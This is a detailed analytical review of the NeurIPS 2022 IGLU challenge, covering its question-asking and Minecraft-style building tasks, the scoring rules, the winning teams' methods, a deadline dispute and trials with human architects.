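| 0 to 0.35 | 0 | Always answering "ambiguous" (0.113) |

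The counts in the last column are calculated for a program that makes as many misses as false alarms.

The organisers thought chasing small gains in F1 was a poor use of research time. Kiseleva and colleagues say they also wanted the bins to encourage teams to work on both tasks. The rule does this within a bin, where only a better ranker can improve an entry's place. But a small difference in F1 across the edge of a bin outweighs any difference in ranking, so an entry with an F1 score of 0.749 and a perfect ranking of the questions would finish below an entry with 0.750 that never put the right question in its top 20.

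### Three winners just above an edge

| Place | Team | F1 | Counts as | MRR@20 | Submissions | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | craftsmanfly | 0.751 | 0.75 | 0.596 | 74 | $4,000 |
| 2 | try1try | 0.766 | 0.75 | 0.592 | 39 | $1,500 |
| 3 | FelipeB | 0.761 | 0.75 | 0.550 | 54 | $1,000 |
| | Baseline | 0.732 | 0.65 | 0.341 | | |

The three winners' F1 scores were 0.001 to 0.016 above the edge at 0.75, and the baseline's was 0.018 below it. The first-place entry had the lowest F1 score of the three. Shi and colleagues list the entries by unrounded F1 score, which puts craftsmanfly seventh. They describe their own entry as third, which is its place by F1 alone.

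If Craftsmanfly had missed one more ambiguity and raised one more false alarm, its F1 score would have fallen to about 0.748, which is in the next bin down. The top ten entries on AIcrowd's combined leaderboard all have a rounded score of 0.75, so the team would have dropped from first place to tenth at best.

The lead over try1try was just as small. A difference of 0.004 in MRR over 164 instructions is about what a team gains by moving the right question from third place to first for a single instruction. Try1try's classifier made roughly four fewer misses and four fewer false alarms, but this earned no credit under the rule. If the organisers had added the two scores, try1try would have won by 1.358 to 1.347. Neither the difference in MRR nor the difference in classification is large enough to show which team had the better system.

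Further down, the ranker mattered a good deal. The team 745H1N had a higher F1 score than craftsmanfly, 0.756, but finished tenth.

### What the rule rewarded

Teams already above 0.75 had the incentive the organisers intended. The next threshold was 0.85, and to reach it a team at 0.751 would have had to cut its misses and false alarms from about 71 of each to 42. No team came close, and the labels were so noisy that it may have been impossible. It made more sense for these teams to leave the classifier alone and improve the ranker.

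A team that started from the baseline had to raise its F1 by another 0.018, or about six fewer misses and six fewer false alarms, before better question ranking could move it past the teams in the 0.75 bin. Its most valuable step was therefore the kind of fine optimisation that the organisers wanted to discourage.

Chance also strongly affected which entries crossed the bin edge at 0.75. With a standard error of about 0.02, a classifier that would average 0.76 over many test sets of this size would score below 0.75 on about three in ten of them. Binning removes the effect of noise within a bin but magnifies it at the edge, and here the edge lay in the middle of the scores. An edge at 0.70 would probably have worked better, because the baseline and all the leading entries would have shared a bin and the ranking of questions would have decided their order.

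Repeated submissions may also have raised teams' scores, because a team that submits dozens of versions and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck on the test set. This applies to the MRR score too, and is another reason to give little weight to differences in the third decimal place.

### A dispute over the deadline

With margins this small, it mattered which submissions counted. The deadline was 31 October 2022. In a post on AIcrowd's forum, *Questions about Leaderboard of NLP Task and organizer*, a competitor wrote that AIcrowd had extended it to 12:00 UTC on 1 November and that the team craftsmanfly had kept submitting after that. The competitor counted 13 attempts by the team in the 24 hours before the extended deadline, all of which failed, and 16 on 1 November, of which 5 succeeded. If those counts are right, all five successes came after the extended deadline. The competitor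 did not give the team's best score before then.

Other teams also had trouble with the evaluation system. On the same forum, felipe_b reported in *Do you see submissions fail at the ranker after the last fix?* that submissions failed at the ranking step without producing any logs, and several others had the same problem. The organisers withheld most logs because entrants could have used them to extract the test data. After losing two submissions on the last day, one entrant eventually worked out that his program had run out of memory on the 16-gigabyte graphics card. Technical failures might have been a reason to accept late entries, but neither thread shows that the organisers accepted any for that reason. Craftsmanfly is still first in the retrospective by Kiseleva and colleagues.

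### How many took part, and which task was harder

The contest attracted 54 teams with 398 participants, according to Kiseleva and colleagues. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge* page lists 1,080 submissions, of which 696 were for the question tasks. Some teams entered only the building task, but at least 32 worked on the question tasks, since the combined leaderboard has a 32nd place for those tasks.

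The prize pool for both tracks was $16,500. This included $3,500 for entries that made an interesting research contribution, regardless of rank. Kiseleva and colleagues announce two research prizes, both won by teams in the building track. The organisers also invited the top three teams in each track to help write the summary paper.

The view of Kiseleva and colleagues that choosing a question is the harder task rests on the number of teams that beat each baseline, 19 for when to ask and 10 for what to ask. The size of the gains points the other way:

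| | Baseline | Best entry | Gain | Share of the distance to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to ask (F1) | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.034 | 13% |
| What to ask (MRR@20) | 0.341 | 0.596 | 0.255 | 39% |

The two scales are not really comparable, and a perfect score is probably out of reach on both. But the gain in F1 is less than twice its standard error, while the gain in MRR is about eight times its standard error.

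The number of teams may reflect the baselines more than the tasks. The when-to-ask baseline is a neural network whose score varies slightly when it is retrained from a different random starting point, so a team could have beaten 0.732 with little more than a few retrained copies. BM25 involves no randomness, and resubmitting it with the same settings would give 0.341 every time. To do better, a team needed another method, but the obvious candidates, ready-made neural rankers, did worse than BM25 when Shi and colleagues tried them. Some teams may also have kept the baseline ranker while they worked on reaching 0.75, as the rule encouraged them to.

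The what-to-ask task seems to have been harder to start on and to have had more room for improvement, but the counts do not show that it is inherently harder.

### What the leading entries had in common

Kiseleva and colleagues list the techniques that the top three teams used, but mostly don't say which team used which. Mohanty and colleagues describe the pipelines in more detail but don't name the teams. The two accounts therefore show only that the techniques were common among the leaders. Nearly all the techniques are ways of coping with a small dataset.

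The leading teams built on pretrained language models and added the state of the world to the input, usually as an English sentence and in a few cases through a separate network for the grid. Describing the world in English has an advantage because a pretrained model has already learned something about words like "green" and "nine" from ordinary text, while a new network for the grid has to learn everything from IGLU's few thousand examples.

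#### Altered copies of the instructions

Clear instructions far outnumber ambiguous ones, so balancing the training set takes five or six extra copies of each ambiguous instruction. Teams altered the copies to avoid exact repeats. Many used Easy Data Augmentation, which replaces a word with a synonym, inserts a random word, swaps two words, or deletes one. They also replaced colours and cut long instructions into segments.

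Some of these operations are safer than others. If the program deletes "yellow" from the clear instruction "Stack four yellow blocks in the north-west corner," the copy is ambiguous but still labeled "clear". Deleting a word from an ambiguous instruction does less harm because the instruction usually stays ambiguous. But if a team alters only the ambiguous instructions, the classifier may learn that scrambled wording means "ambiguous", which is a poor rule for real instructions.

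Replacing colours is better suited to this data. Whether an instruction is clear rarely depends on which colour it names, so the label stays correct if the program makes the same change in the instruction, the world and the question. With six colours, an example that involves one colour has 6 versions and an example with two has 6 × 5 = 30. But if the program changes only the instruction, "the highest green block" may become "the highest purple block" in a world with no purple blocks. Kiseleva and colleagues do not say how the teams handled this.

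Splitting instructions into sentences creates a problem with labels. One instruction in the data has three sentences, and the second worker asked only about the first, which was to remove "the rightmost purple block". After the split, the first sentence can keep its label and its question, but nobody has judged the other two on their own.

#### Further training on building dialogues

Some teams trained their language model on related texts before training it on the contest data. These texts included the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus and IGLU's own multi-turn games. The idea comes from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020). A model such as BERT first learns from general text by guessing hidden words. Gururangan and colleagues continued this training on text from the model's intended field before training it on labelled examples. In tests on eight classification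 tasks across four fields (biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews), this improved results with both large and small amounts of labelled data. Continuing on the task's own unlabelled text helped further.

The method suits IGLU because the extra text doesn't have to be labelled as clear or unclear. Architects in the older corpus also use "row", "column" and "on top of" much as IGLU's workers do. However, the older corpus has only about 15,600 messages, so the gains that Gururangan and colleagues report may not carry over in full.

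#### The Fast Gradient Method

The last shared technique, the Fast Gradient Method, guards against overfitting. During training, the program changes each example slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

Adversarial training began with images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. Training on such pictures also made a network somewhat more accurate on ordinary ones, and cut one network's error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

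Words are harder to change slightly, because there is nothing just next to "green". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore changed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the words inside the network. Let s be all the embeddings of an instruction in one long list, y the correct label, and p(y | s) the probability that the model gives to that label. Training on one example then goes as follows:

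1. Compute the gradient g of log p(y | s) with respect to s. It shows how much the log-probability of the correct label rises or falls when each number in s changes a little.
2. Take a step of fixed length ε against the gradient: r = −ε × g / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the original and the altered example together: loss = −log p(y | s) − log p(y | s + r).

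Suppose s has only two numbers, g is (3, −4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.1. Then r is (−0.06, 0.08), and the log-probability changes by about 3 × (−0.06) + (−4) × 0.08 = −0.5. A probability of 0.90 for the correct label would fall to about 0.55. A step of the same length in the direction (0.08, 0.06) would barely change the log-probability, since 3 × 0.08 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.

Random noise is a weak substitute for adversarial changes. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per word, so an 18-word instruction has about 13,800. In a space that large, a random step is nearly at right angles to the gradient and typically has less than 1% of the effect of the worst step. When Miyato and colleagues compared the two on film reviews, every adversarial method did better than every version with random changes.

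They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size. Otherwise, a network could learn embeddings with values so large that a step of length ε would have little effect.

For IGLU, the method reasonably assumes that a tiny change in the embeddings should not turn a clear instruction into an ambiguous one. It also assumes that the label is right. If a worker called an instruction ambiguous and most people would not, the method trains the model to give the same label to similar inputs. It also delays overfitting but doesn't rule it out. Miyato and colleagues found that a model trained this way on 25,000 labelled reviews still overfitted eventually, and IGLU's training set is about a quarter of that size.

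Kiseleva and colleagues cite both papers but do not say which formula the teams used. Goodfellow and colleagues' version changes every number by the same amount, ε × sign(gradient of the loss), while the version for text keeps the total length of the step fixed.

### Which ingredients helped

The text description of the world is the only technique with a separate result, the gain of 2.9 points in F1 over the BERT baseline, though Mohanty and colleagues do not say whether the two classifiers were otherwise identical. The altered copies, the extra training and the Fast Gradient Method have only whole-pipeline scores. Kiseleva and colleagues write that the Fast Gradient Method "showed superior performance" but give no number.

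Mohanty and colleagues report that the best ranker combined a sentence describing the blocks, altered copies of training examples, further training on building dialogues, the Fast Gradient Method and a contrastive loss. It is hard to tell which of these produced its lead over BM25, since any one might account for most of it and some might have contributed nothing.

Another team's result suggests that the extras did matter as a group. Shi and colleagues trained BERT-like rankers on the same contest's data as plain yes-or-no classifiers and found no significant improvement, so the difference must lie in the method. But they used the rankers only to reorder candidates that BM25 had already ranked, which could explain part of the gap.

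It is also unclear how many of the losing teams used these techniques. If most of them also used altered copies and the Fast Gradient Method, those techniques do not explain why the leaders won.

Researchers usually settle this with an ablation, in which they retrain the system without one component and measure how far the score falls. The 164 ambiguous test instructions are too few to reliably detect a component that adds 0.02 to MRR, because the standard error is about 0.03. A team could use the 892 ambiguous training instructions instead. If it trained on ten folds, as the frozen DeBERTa ranker's team did, it could test each model on the fold that model had not seen. This would give a score over all 892 instructions and reduce the standard error to about 0.013.

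## The 2022 building task

The 2022 competition also had a building track, again for builders that could not ask questions. In their retrospective, Kiseleva and colleagues set out a plan in which a program would first decide whether an instruction was clear, and the builder would act only once it was. The contest had no such check before building, so a builder had to guess when an instruction left out a colour.

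### GridWorld

A builder that can make any structure needs far more training than the single-structure baselines of 2021, and the Malmo environment was too slow to provide it. The organisers therefore wrote GridWorld for 2022, a simplified Minecraft in Python that leaves out the many features IGLU never used. Kiseleva and colleagues report in the 2022 proposal that GridWorld runs 17,000 steps a second when it doesn't draw the builder's view, 85 times as fast as the Malmo environment. One of their training runs took a billion steps and finished in 15 hours on a machine with one graphics card. A single copy of the Malmo environment, at about 200 steps a second, would have needed 58 days.

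Each episode starts partway through a recorded game. The organisers split the conversation into context messages, which describe blocks already standing, and target messages, which describe the changes still to be made. GridWorld puts the context blocks in place before the builder's first move. The builder has 14 basic actions: it can do nothing, step in four directions, jump, place a block, break a block, or select one of the six colours. It can also turn its view by any angle.

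As in 2021, builders could read their exact position and the contents of the grid only during training. One entrant's builder crashed in evaluation because it tried to look up its position. AIcrowd replied on the contest's forum that neither the position nor the grid was available during evaluation, and that it had removed both from the local testing version too. A builder therefore had to keep track of its own position and any blocks behind it.

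The reward for training was simpler than in 2021. It was just the change in M, the number of matching blocks under the best alignment:

reward at step t = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁

Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final number of matches minus the initial number. The 2021 total, 3M − B, also subtracted a point for every block standing, but the formula in the 2022 proposal has no such penalty. A builder trained only on the 2022 formula would lose no reward for placing extra blocks around the zone, although those blocks would lower its score in the contest. Teams could design their own training rewards, as the winning team did.

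### Scoring the changes

In the proposal, Kiseleva and colleagues planned to compare the entire finished structure with the target, which would have given builders credit for blocks that were there from the start. If 15 blocks are standing and the instruction calls for three more, a builder that does nothing has a precision of 15/15, a recall of 15/18 and an F1 score of 0.91. The contest compared only the changes, so that builder would score 0.

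Suppose the instruction is to place five red blocks in a row, one row north of the centre. The builder puts red blocks in four of the five cells, a blue block in the fifth, and one more red block somewhere else. The score then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the starting world from the finished one, which gives the 6 changes the builder made.
2. Subtract the starting world from the target, which gives the 5 changes it should have made.
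3. Count the changes that agree in both cell and colour. There are 4.
4. Compute precision, 4/6 or 0.67, and recall, 4/5 or 0.80. Their harmonic mean is an F1 of 0.73.

With C correct changes, D changes made and T changes required, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (D + T) = 2 × 4 / (6 + 5) = 0.73

The pseudocode that Mohanty and colleagues published in 2024 swaps the names "precision" and "recall". It divides the correct changes by the size of the target to get precision, and by the number of changes made to get recall. F1 is the same either way because swapping D and T doesn't change its value, but it's unclear which measure each name refers to in the published results.

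The same paper is also unclear about whether the score depends on where a structure is built. Its pseudocode finds the position in which the builder's changes overlap most with the target, and then counts the correct ones. Yet the text says the automatic metrics "do not account for shifts or translations". This could mean that the score penalizes a structure in the wrong place, which would contradict the pseudocode, or that it does not penalize the error. The second reading seems more likely, because it agrees with the pseudocode and because the sentence is about corrections from human players that the score did not capture.

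If the score used a search like the training reward's, it was lenient. That search tries four rotations and up to 23 × 23 horizontal shifts, for a maximum of 2,116 alignments, skipping any that would cut off part of the target. A builder that put the red row south of the centre would still get full marks. It could also ignore the blocks already standing, because the search moves only the changes. If the instruction was to put one red block on top of a blue one, a red block anywhere at the right height would get full marks.

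The test set had 96 tasks. Mohanty and colleagues ran each builder twice on every task and required it to finish all 192 episodes within an hour on a machine with one 16-gigabyte graphics card. That allows just under 19 seconds per episode if the episodes run one after another. *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* (Skrynnik, Volovikova and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit of 500 steps per episode, which leaves about 38 milliseconds per step.

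The final score is an average over the tasks, weighted by the number of blocks to add or remove, so large structures account for most of the result. For example, a builder that scores 1.0 on a two-block task and 0.2 on an 18-block task has a weighted average of (2 × 1.0 + 18 × 0.2) / 20, or 0.28, compared with a plain average of 0.6.

### The baseline

AIcrowd's *New Multitask Hierarchical Baseline for RL Task and additional $1,500 prizes* introduced the organisers' baseline, which combines a language model that plans the structure, a fixed rule that orders the blocks, and a learned policy that places them one at a time. It describes the baseline as a program that "fully solves" the task. Since the baseline scored 0.150, this must mean that it covers every step from interpreting the text to placing the blocks.

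The language model is T5-large, with 770 million parameters. Skrynnik and colleagues trained it to translate the architect's words into short commands. In an example from the retrospective, "stack four yellow blocks, one atop the other" becomes:

- put initial yellow block
- put yellow 1 upper
- put yellow 2 upper
- put yellow 3 upper

Another piece of code turns the commands into a grid. To get more training data, Skrynnik and colleagues repeated each example with the colours swapped in every possible way.

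The model's input does not include the blocks. Skrynnik and colleagues call this the biggest shortcoming of the approach, and partly made up for it by adding the last three instructions and their commands to the input. The model can identify "the highest block" only if those commands show which block it is. They also removed everything the builder had written from the training conversations. If a human builder had asked about a colour and the architect had replied "green", the model's input contained the answer without the question.

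The ordering rule goes from bottom to top and from left to right so that finished blocks don't get in the builder's way. For a floating block, the rule has the builder place a full column from the ground up, then a second column to stand on while removing the supports, and finally remove the second column. A block with three empty cells below it takes seven subtasks (three supports, the block itself and three removals), not counting those for the second column.

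The policy receives one subtask at a time, along with the image, the compass reading and the block counts. Skrynnik and colleagues trained it with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that NeuroAI had used in 2021, on a billion steps of building random structures. The reward for placing a block depended on its distance from the right cell, counted in steps along the three axes of the grid. It was 1 for the right cell, 0.25 for a neighbouring one, 0.05 at a distance of two, and slightly negative beyond three. The policy also received an extra 0.5 for correctly placing a block under its own feet, which helped it climb, and 1 for correctly signalling that a subtask was finished.

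Small failure rates compound over a structure. In the proposal, an earlier policy that could read the grid directly completed almost 90% of its subtasks but only 25% of whole tasks. Similarly, if each block has an independent 0.9 probability of success, the probability of completing a 13-block structure correctly is 0.9¹³, or about 25%.

To separate planning errors from placing errors, Skrynnik and colleagues also scored a hypothetical builder that places every block exactly where the language model specifies.

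| F1 score | All structures | Tall | Floating blocks | Tricky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full baseline | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.071 | 0.021 |
| Same plans, perfect placing | 0.270 | 0.366 | 0.118 | 0.104 |

They describe the overall difference as marginal, but on tall structures, placing blocks perfectly more than doubles the score. Most of the errors still come from the plans, since a builder that carries them out perfectly reaches only 0.270. IGLU's documentation for the baseline shows the same pattern in another test, where the full program scored 0.258 and its plans alone scored 0.313.

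### Three teams above the baseline

The building track had 15 active teams, and three of them beat the baseline.

| Team | Submissions | Average steps per episode | "Precision" | "Recall" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 89 | 391 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.254 |
| FelipeB | 18 | 283 | 0.335 | 0.153 | 0.178 |
| Chuang | 31 | 294 | 0.303 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Baseline | | 281 | 0.256 | 0.134 | 0.150 |

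The F1 scores are lower than the harmonic means of the "precision" and "recall" columns because the organisers computed F1 for each task before averaging. Recall divided by precision gives roughly the number of changes a builder made for each one required. If the columns use the normal definitions, FelipeB's builder made fewer than half as many changes as required. If they follow the pseudocode, which swaps the two names, it made more than twice as many. Either way, Happy Iglu's builder came closest to the required number.

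On AIcrowd's leaderboard, the next five teams scored between 0.138 and 0.149, and the remaining seven scored 0.053 or less. The five teams' entries are probably lightly modified copies of the baseline. If so, chance and small adjustments can make such copies' scores differ by about 0.01. That is more than Chuang's 0.006 lead over the baseline but much less than Happy Iglu's 0.076 lead over second place.

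#### Happy Iglu

Happy Iglu replaced the whole pipeline with a single network that maps what the builder reads and sees directly to actions. COCO-LM, a pretrained language model, turns each instruction into a vector. An image network processes the view, and a smaller network processes hand-made features such as the compass direction and colour counts. The combined result goes into a transformer, which can also use the builder's earlier observations. *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024) describes this transformer as one designed for fine-tuning language models. According to the retrospective, however, the team left COCO-LM frozen and used the transformer to account for what the builder could not currently see.

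Happy Iglu also found a legitimate use for information that was available only during training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions, and a critic, needed only during training, helps to judge them by estimating how much reward will follow. The team gave the critic the target and the true grid but kept both hidden from the policy. The team also trained the network to reconstruct the grid from its observations, so the network had to remember blocks that had gone out of view. The reward included the F1 score itself as well as specific bonuses and penalties.

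This builder could use its view to interpret an instruction, whereas the baseline's language model planned without visual input. That is a plausible reason for its lead, but the team also changed the reward, the memory and the training, and the retrospective gives no results with any one of these left out. The winner was still weak in absolute terms. On a task that requires 20 changes, its F1 of 0.254 corresponds to making 20 changes and getting about five right.

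#### Chuang

Chuang kept the baseline's policy but replaced its T5 planner with a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team adapted a model that makes videos from text, using the grid's third dimension in place of time. A diffusion model produces all the blocks together and can adjust them to one another, whereas T5 writes its commands in sequence, so an early mistake can affect every later block.

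The team put the starting grid before each instruction, giving the planner the information that T5 lacked. This worked better than T5 in the team's own tests, but most of the improvement disappeared on the hidden test set. Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that the builder had trouble reconstructing the starting grid. It could not read the grid during evaluation, so the team had it explore the zone first and work out the block positions from what it saw. Any block it missed or misplaced would have given the planner an incorrect starting grid. Chuang and Happy Iglu received the two research prizes.

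#### FelipeB

FelipeB replaced T5 with PEGASUS, a language model pretrained to write summaries, and kept the rest of the baseline. The choice makes sense because turning a long, chatty instruction into a few commands resembles summarising. The team trained with a history of 10 architect messages and used all the available history in evaluation.

FelipeB was the only team to win a prize in both tracks, placing second in the building task and third in the question tasks. Happy Iglu had the best builder by far but came 30th in the question tasks, in the same F1 bin as the baseline. AIcrowd's overall leaderboard added each team's two ranks, which put FelipeB first.

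### A large gain in BLEU and a small one in F1

FelipeB's change raised the planner's BLEU score from 0.3 to 0.95 out of 1, while the whole builder's F1 score rose from 0.150 to 0.178.

The small gain probably came from inaccurate plans, since poor placing can't explain it. In the two tests of the baseline, the full program scored 76% and 82% of what its plans would have scored with perfect placing. If FelipeB's plans had been 95% right on the test tasks, the builder should have scored above 0.7. It scored 0.178, so its plans would probably have scored an F1 of only 0.22 to 0.24 with perfect placing.

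Part of the explanation may be how the team measured BLEU. A planner's score is meaningful only on examples it has not learned from, and the baseline's training method makes many recoloured copies of every example. If "stack four yellow blocks" is in the training set and "stack four red blocks" is in the validation set, a model can score well by reproducing the first with the colour changed. When FelipeB tried to keep all versions of an episode on the same side of the split, the improvements in BLEU were inconsistent. In another run, recoloured training examples had ended up in the validation set. Kiseleva and colleagues do not say which split produced the 0.95, but leaked examples would make such a high score easy to get on text this formulaic.

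Oddly, the model from the faulty split was also the team's best on the hidden test. The leak made the validation score unreliable, but it didn't necessarily harm the model. It let the model train on some version of almost every episode, including those a proper split would have withheld entirely. With so little data, the extra episodes may have helped the model more than a reliable validation score would have. The result may also have been luck, since the team compared several versions of the model on the hidden test.

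As with the architect's messages in 2021, output with a serious mistake can still get a high BLEU score. The four commands for the yellow stack contain 16 words. If a model wrote "right" instead of "upper" all three times, the other 13 words would still match, for a BLEU-1 score of 0.81. But the blocks would form a row on the ground instead of a stack, and only the first would be correct, so F1 would be 0.25. If the model wrote "red" instead of "yellow" throughout, BLEU-1 would be 0.75 and F1 would be 0.

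The commands also give positions relative to the first block, but the command that places that block, "put initial yellow block", doesn't specify a location. A model could therefore reproduce the commands perfectly and still put the structure in the wrong place. Whether this lowered the F1 score depends on whether the search for the best position was used.

*Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments* (2024) used IGLU's task to test planning whole shapes instead of single blocks, which would leave fewer details to get wrong. It used the three winning builders as baselines and the competition's F1 as the measure. One version of its planner lists the coordinates of each block. Another groups blocks that occur together into boxes, so a row of five red blocks becomes one item.

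### Two scripted builders

The organisers disqualified two other entries. Both had replaced the baseline's learned policy with a handwritten script. The script moved the builder into a corner of the area it was allowed to walk in, then placed the blocks with a fixed series of actions, without using any observations.

The builder can use the corner to find its position, one of the facts that the organisers withheld during evaluation, without looking at the image. If it keeps walking north and then east, the boundary eventually stops it in both directions, wherever it started. From that known position, it can count its steps to any cell.

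According to Kiseleva and colleagues, the entries broke a rule against using external fields or special properties of the environment during evaluation, but this is not clear-cut. The draft rules in the 2022 proposal allowed "hardcoded heuristic-based or rule-based agents", and the baseline's own ordering module is a set of fixed rules. As described, the scripts used only ordinary moves and read no hidden data. It is debatable whether a wall counts as a special property of the environment, since any builder can walk into one.

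The organisers still had good reason to object, because they wanted builders that navigate by sight, as a robot in an unfamiliar room would have to. A fixed script works only where the boundary is always in the same place and every step has the same length. The retrospective doesn't give the two entries' scores, but tests of the baseline suggest how much a script could gain. If the baseline had placed every block exactly as planned, it would probably have scored between 0.18 and 0.20 in the contest, enough for second place ahead of FelipeB, without understanding the instructions any better.

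## Trials with people, and whether clarification improves the building

The automatic score for the building task relied on recorded conversations between human architects and human builders, so the architect could not point out the mistake if a program misplaced a block. For a more realistic test, the organisers had people play the architect with three builders from 2022: Brain Agent (Happy Iglu's winning entry), MHB-Pegasus (FelipeB's second-placed entry) and the organisers' baseline.

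The games took place on Greenlands, a platform built around a modified Minecraft server with help from Microsoft staff. Because Minecraft's physics differ slightly from those of GridWorld, where the builders had trained, Greenlands ran each builder in GridWorld and copied the results into Minecraft.

Mohanty and colleagues recruited architects on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A game went as follows:

1. The architect flies around the world and compares the target structure with the builder's zone, which has compass directions marked on it.
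2. The architect types an instruction and ends the turn with a command.
3. The builder receives the current world and the whole chat so far. It acts until it reaches a step limit or signals that its turn is over.
4. The two take turns until the architect marks the structure as complete or decides that the builder can no longer finish it.

Each worker played the same task twice, with a different builder each time, in random order. The builders were identified only as "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". The worker then had to choose the better one and could not call it a tie.

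### Did people prefer the builders with higher scores?

The trial produced 45 comparisons. In the last three columns, the row's builder has the first number of wins.

| Builder | F1 in the contest | Wins | Against Brain Agent | Against the baseline | Against MHB-Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 17 of 30 | | 7–6 | 10–7 |
| Baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 | 6–7 | | 9–6 |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 13 of 32 | 7–10 | 6–9 | |

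Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation between people's preferences and the automatic scores, though they warn that the result may not generalise. Brain Agent came first on both measures, but people preferred the baseline to MHB-Pegasus, reversing the automatic order. Over all 45 comparisons, the builder with the higher F1 score won 23 times (7 + 10 + 6), or 51%, about what would be expected by chance.

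The size of the wins in the trials with people doesn't follow the F1 scores either. Brain Agent's largest lead in F1 was over the baseline, but that was also its narrowest win in the trials. The same builder came first on both measures, but this is weak evidence that they agree, because a random ranking of three builders would put that builder first one time in three.

None of the individual results is far from chance. If workers had chosen at random, Brain Agent would have won at least 17 of its 30 games with probability

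P = Σ C(30, k) / 2³⁰ for k = 17 to 30 ≈ 0.29

The same calculation gives 0.31 for a result of 10–7 or better and 0.30 for 9–6 or better. A chi-squared test combines the three pairings:

χ² = Σ (wins − losses)² / games = 1/13 + 9/17 + 9/15 ≈ 1.21

With three degrees of freedom, random choices would give a value at least this large about 75% of the time. The trial therefore provides no real evidence that people preferred any builder to another, including the baseline to MHB-Pegasus.

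The 45 comparisons also don't show that the automatic score is useless, because the true rate at which people prefer the higher-scoring builder could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 65%. The organisers would have needed about 200 comparisons of a single pair of builders to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference between them.

### What the architects complained about

The written comments are more informative than the votes. Mohanty and colleagues conclude from the comments that no builder completed its tasks or met people's expectations. Workers often had to choose between two failed attempts, which may be why their choices look random.

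All three builders sometimes ended their turns without doing anything. One worker reported that the baseline responded to the first command by backing up and looking down, then did nothing more. Workers also complained about wrong colours, and about builders that removed the wrong blocks or could not remove any. Brain Agent sometimes placed blocks and immediately deleted them.

Several builders started sensibly and then began to act at random. Brain Agent placed the three blue blocks a worker had asked for, but they faced the wrong way. When the worker asked for a correction, Brain Agent started placing and breaking blocks at random.

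This probably happened because the builders were trained on recordings in which a human had carried out the earlier instructions. After a program makes a mistake, the blocks no longer match the conversation, and the architect starts writing about the mistake. The baseline's planner is poorly suited to this situation because it never receives the blocks as input, and MHB-Pegasus has much the same design.

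Workers also often complained about location. One wrote that MHB-Pegasus "kept building in the middle" whatever location the instruction gave. The automatic score may not have penalized this fault, since its published pseudocode allows for shifted structures, but an architect who wanted the blocks beside an existing tower would notice it.

### No builder could ask

The organisers had hoped for programs that would both ask and build, but no entry in the contest did both. GridWorld had no action for sending a message, so a builder could not ask questions. Mohanty and colleagues don't mention any added component for questions in their descriptions of the winning builders.

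By the time of the trial, most of the parts needed for a builder that could ask questions existed. FelipeB had won prizes for both a builder and a system that chose questions. Greenlands had a chat channel and, unlike the training environment, a human architect who could answer. A team could have used FelipeB's question system to question the architect before its builder acted.

Asking clarifying questions probably would not have helped much in 2022. A builder that places blue blocks when told to use red ones would gain little from asking which colour to use.

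### A builder with simulated help

Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), a group that included several of the competition's organisers, ran the first test on IGLU's data of a builder that asks clarifying questions. In *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, they removed walking and images from the task. Their builder, a small language model called BART-base, received the architect's messages and a description of the blocks in words, such as "2 left 1 up 3 higher", and wrote the locations of new blocks in the same form.

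The researchers then gave the builder four kinds of help, all generated by a script rather than a person. The script read the correct answer from the target and inserted it into a sentence, which the researchers added to the instruction during both training and testing.

The table gives the average number of blocks that matched the target, which had 3.4 blocks on average. It also gives a penalty based on the squared distance between each placed block and the nearest correct one, where lower is better.

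| Help | Example | Matching blocks | Change | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.26 | | 12.64 |
| Region | "Place the block in the top left region." | 1.39 | +10% | 11.64 |
| Number to place | "You should place 3 blocks." | 1.32 | +5% | 18.93 |
| Direction, after a first attempt | "Look left" | 1.66 | +32% | 11.66 |
| Number of mistakes, after a first attempt | "2 blocks are wrong." | 1.46 | +16% | 16.18 |
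| Answer to the builder's own question | | 1.29 | +2% | 13.07 |

Mehta and colleagues write that all four kinds of help improved both measures, but the distance penalty rose with two of the four. They also put the gain from giving the number of mistakes at about 25%, but it is 16% by their own figures.

The last row is the one that involves asking. To decide when to ask, the builder went through four steps:

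1. It predicted the blocks without any help.
2. Separate classifiers guessed what each kind of help would be, and the builder made a new prediction with each guess.
3. If one of the guesses changed the number of blocks by more than a set threshold, the builder treated itself as confused and asked about that kind of help, for instance "What quadrant should the block be placed in?"
4. It received the true answer and predicted again.

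The idea is sensible, since a hint should make little difference when the builder is already sure what the instruction means it to do. But the improvement was only 0.03 blocks, which is about half its standard error with 1,238 test examples if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The distance penalty became slightly worse. The average includes turns on which the builder asked nothing, so the benefit could be larger on the turns where it did ask.

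Another result makes the experiment harder to interpret. Mehta and colleagues also gave the builder the classifiers' guesses as help, with no human input. The guessed directions were right only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four directions at random. Yet with these guesses the builder matched 1.74 blocks, more than the 1.66 it matched with perfectly accurate directions, and its distance penalty fell to 5.10.

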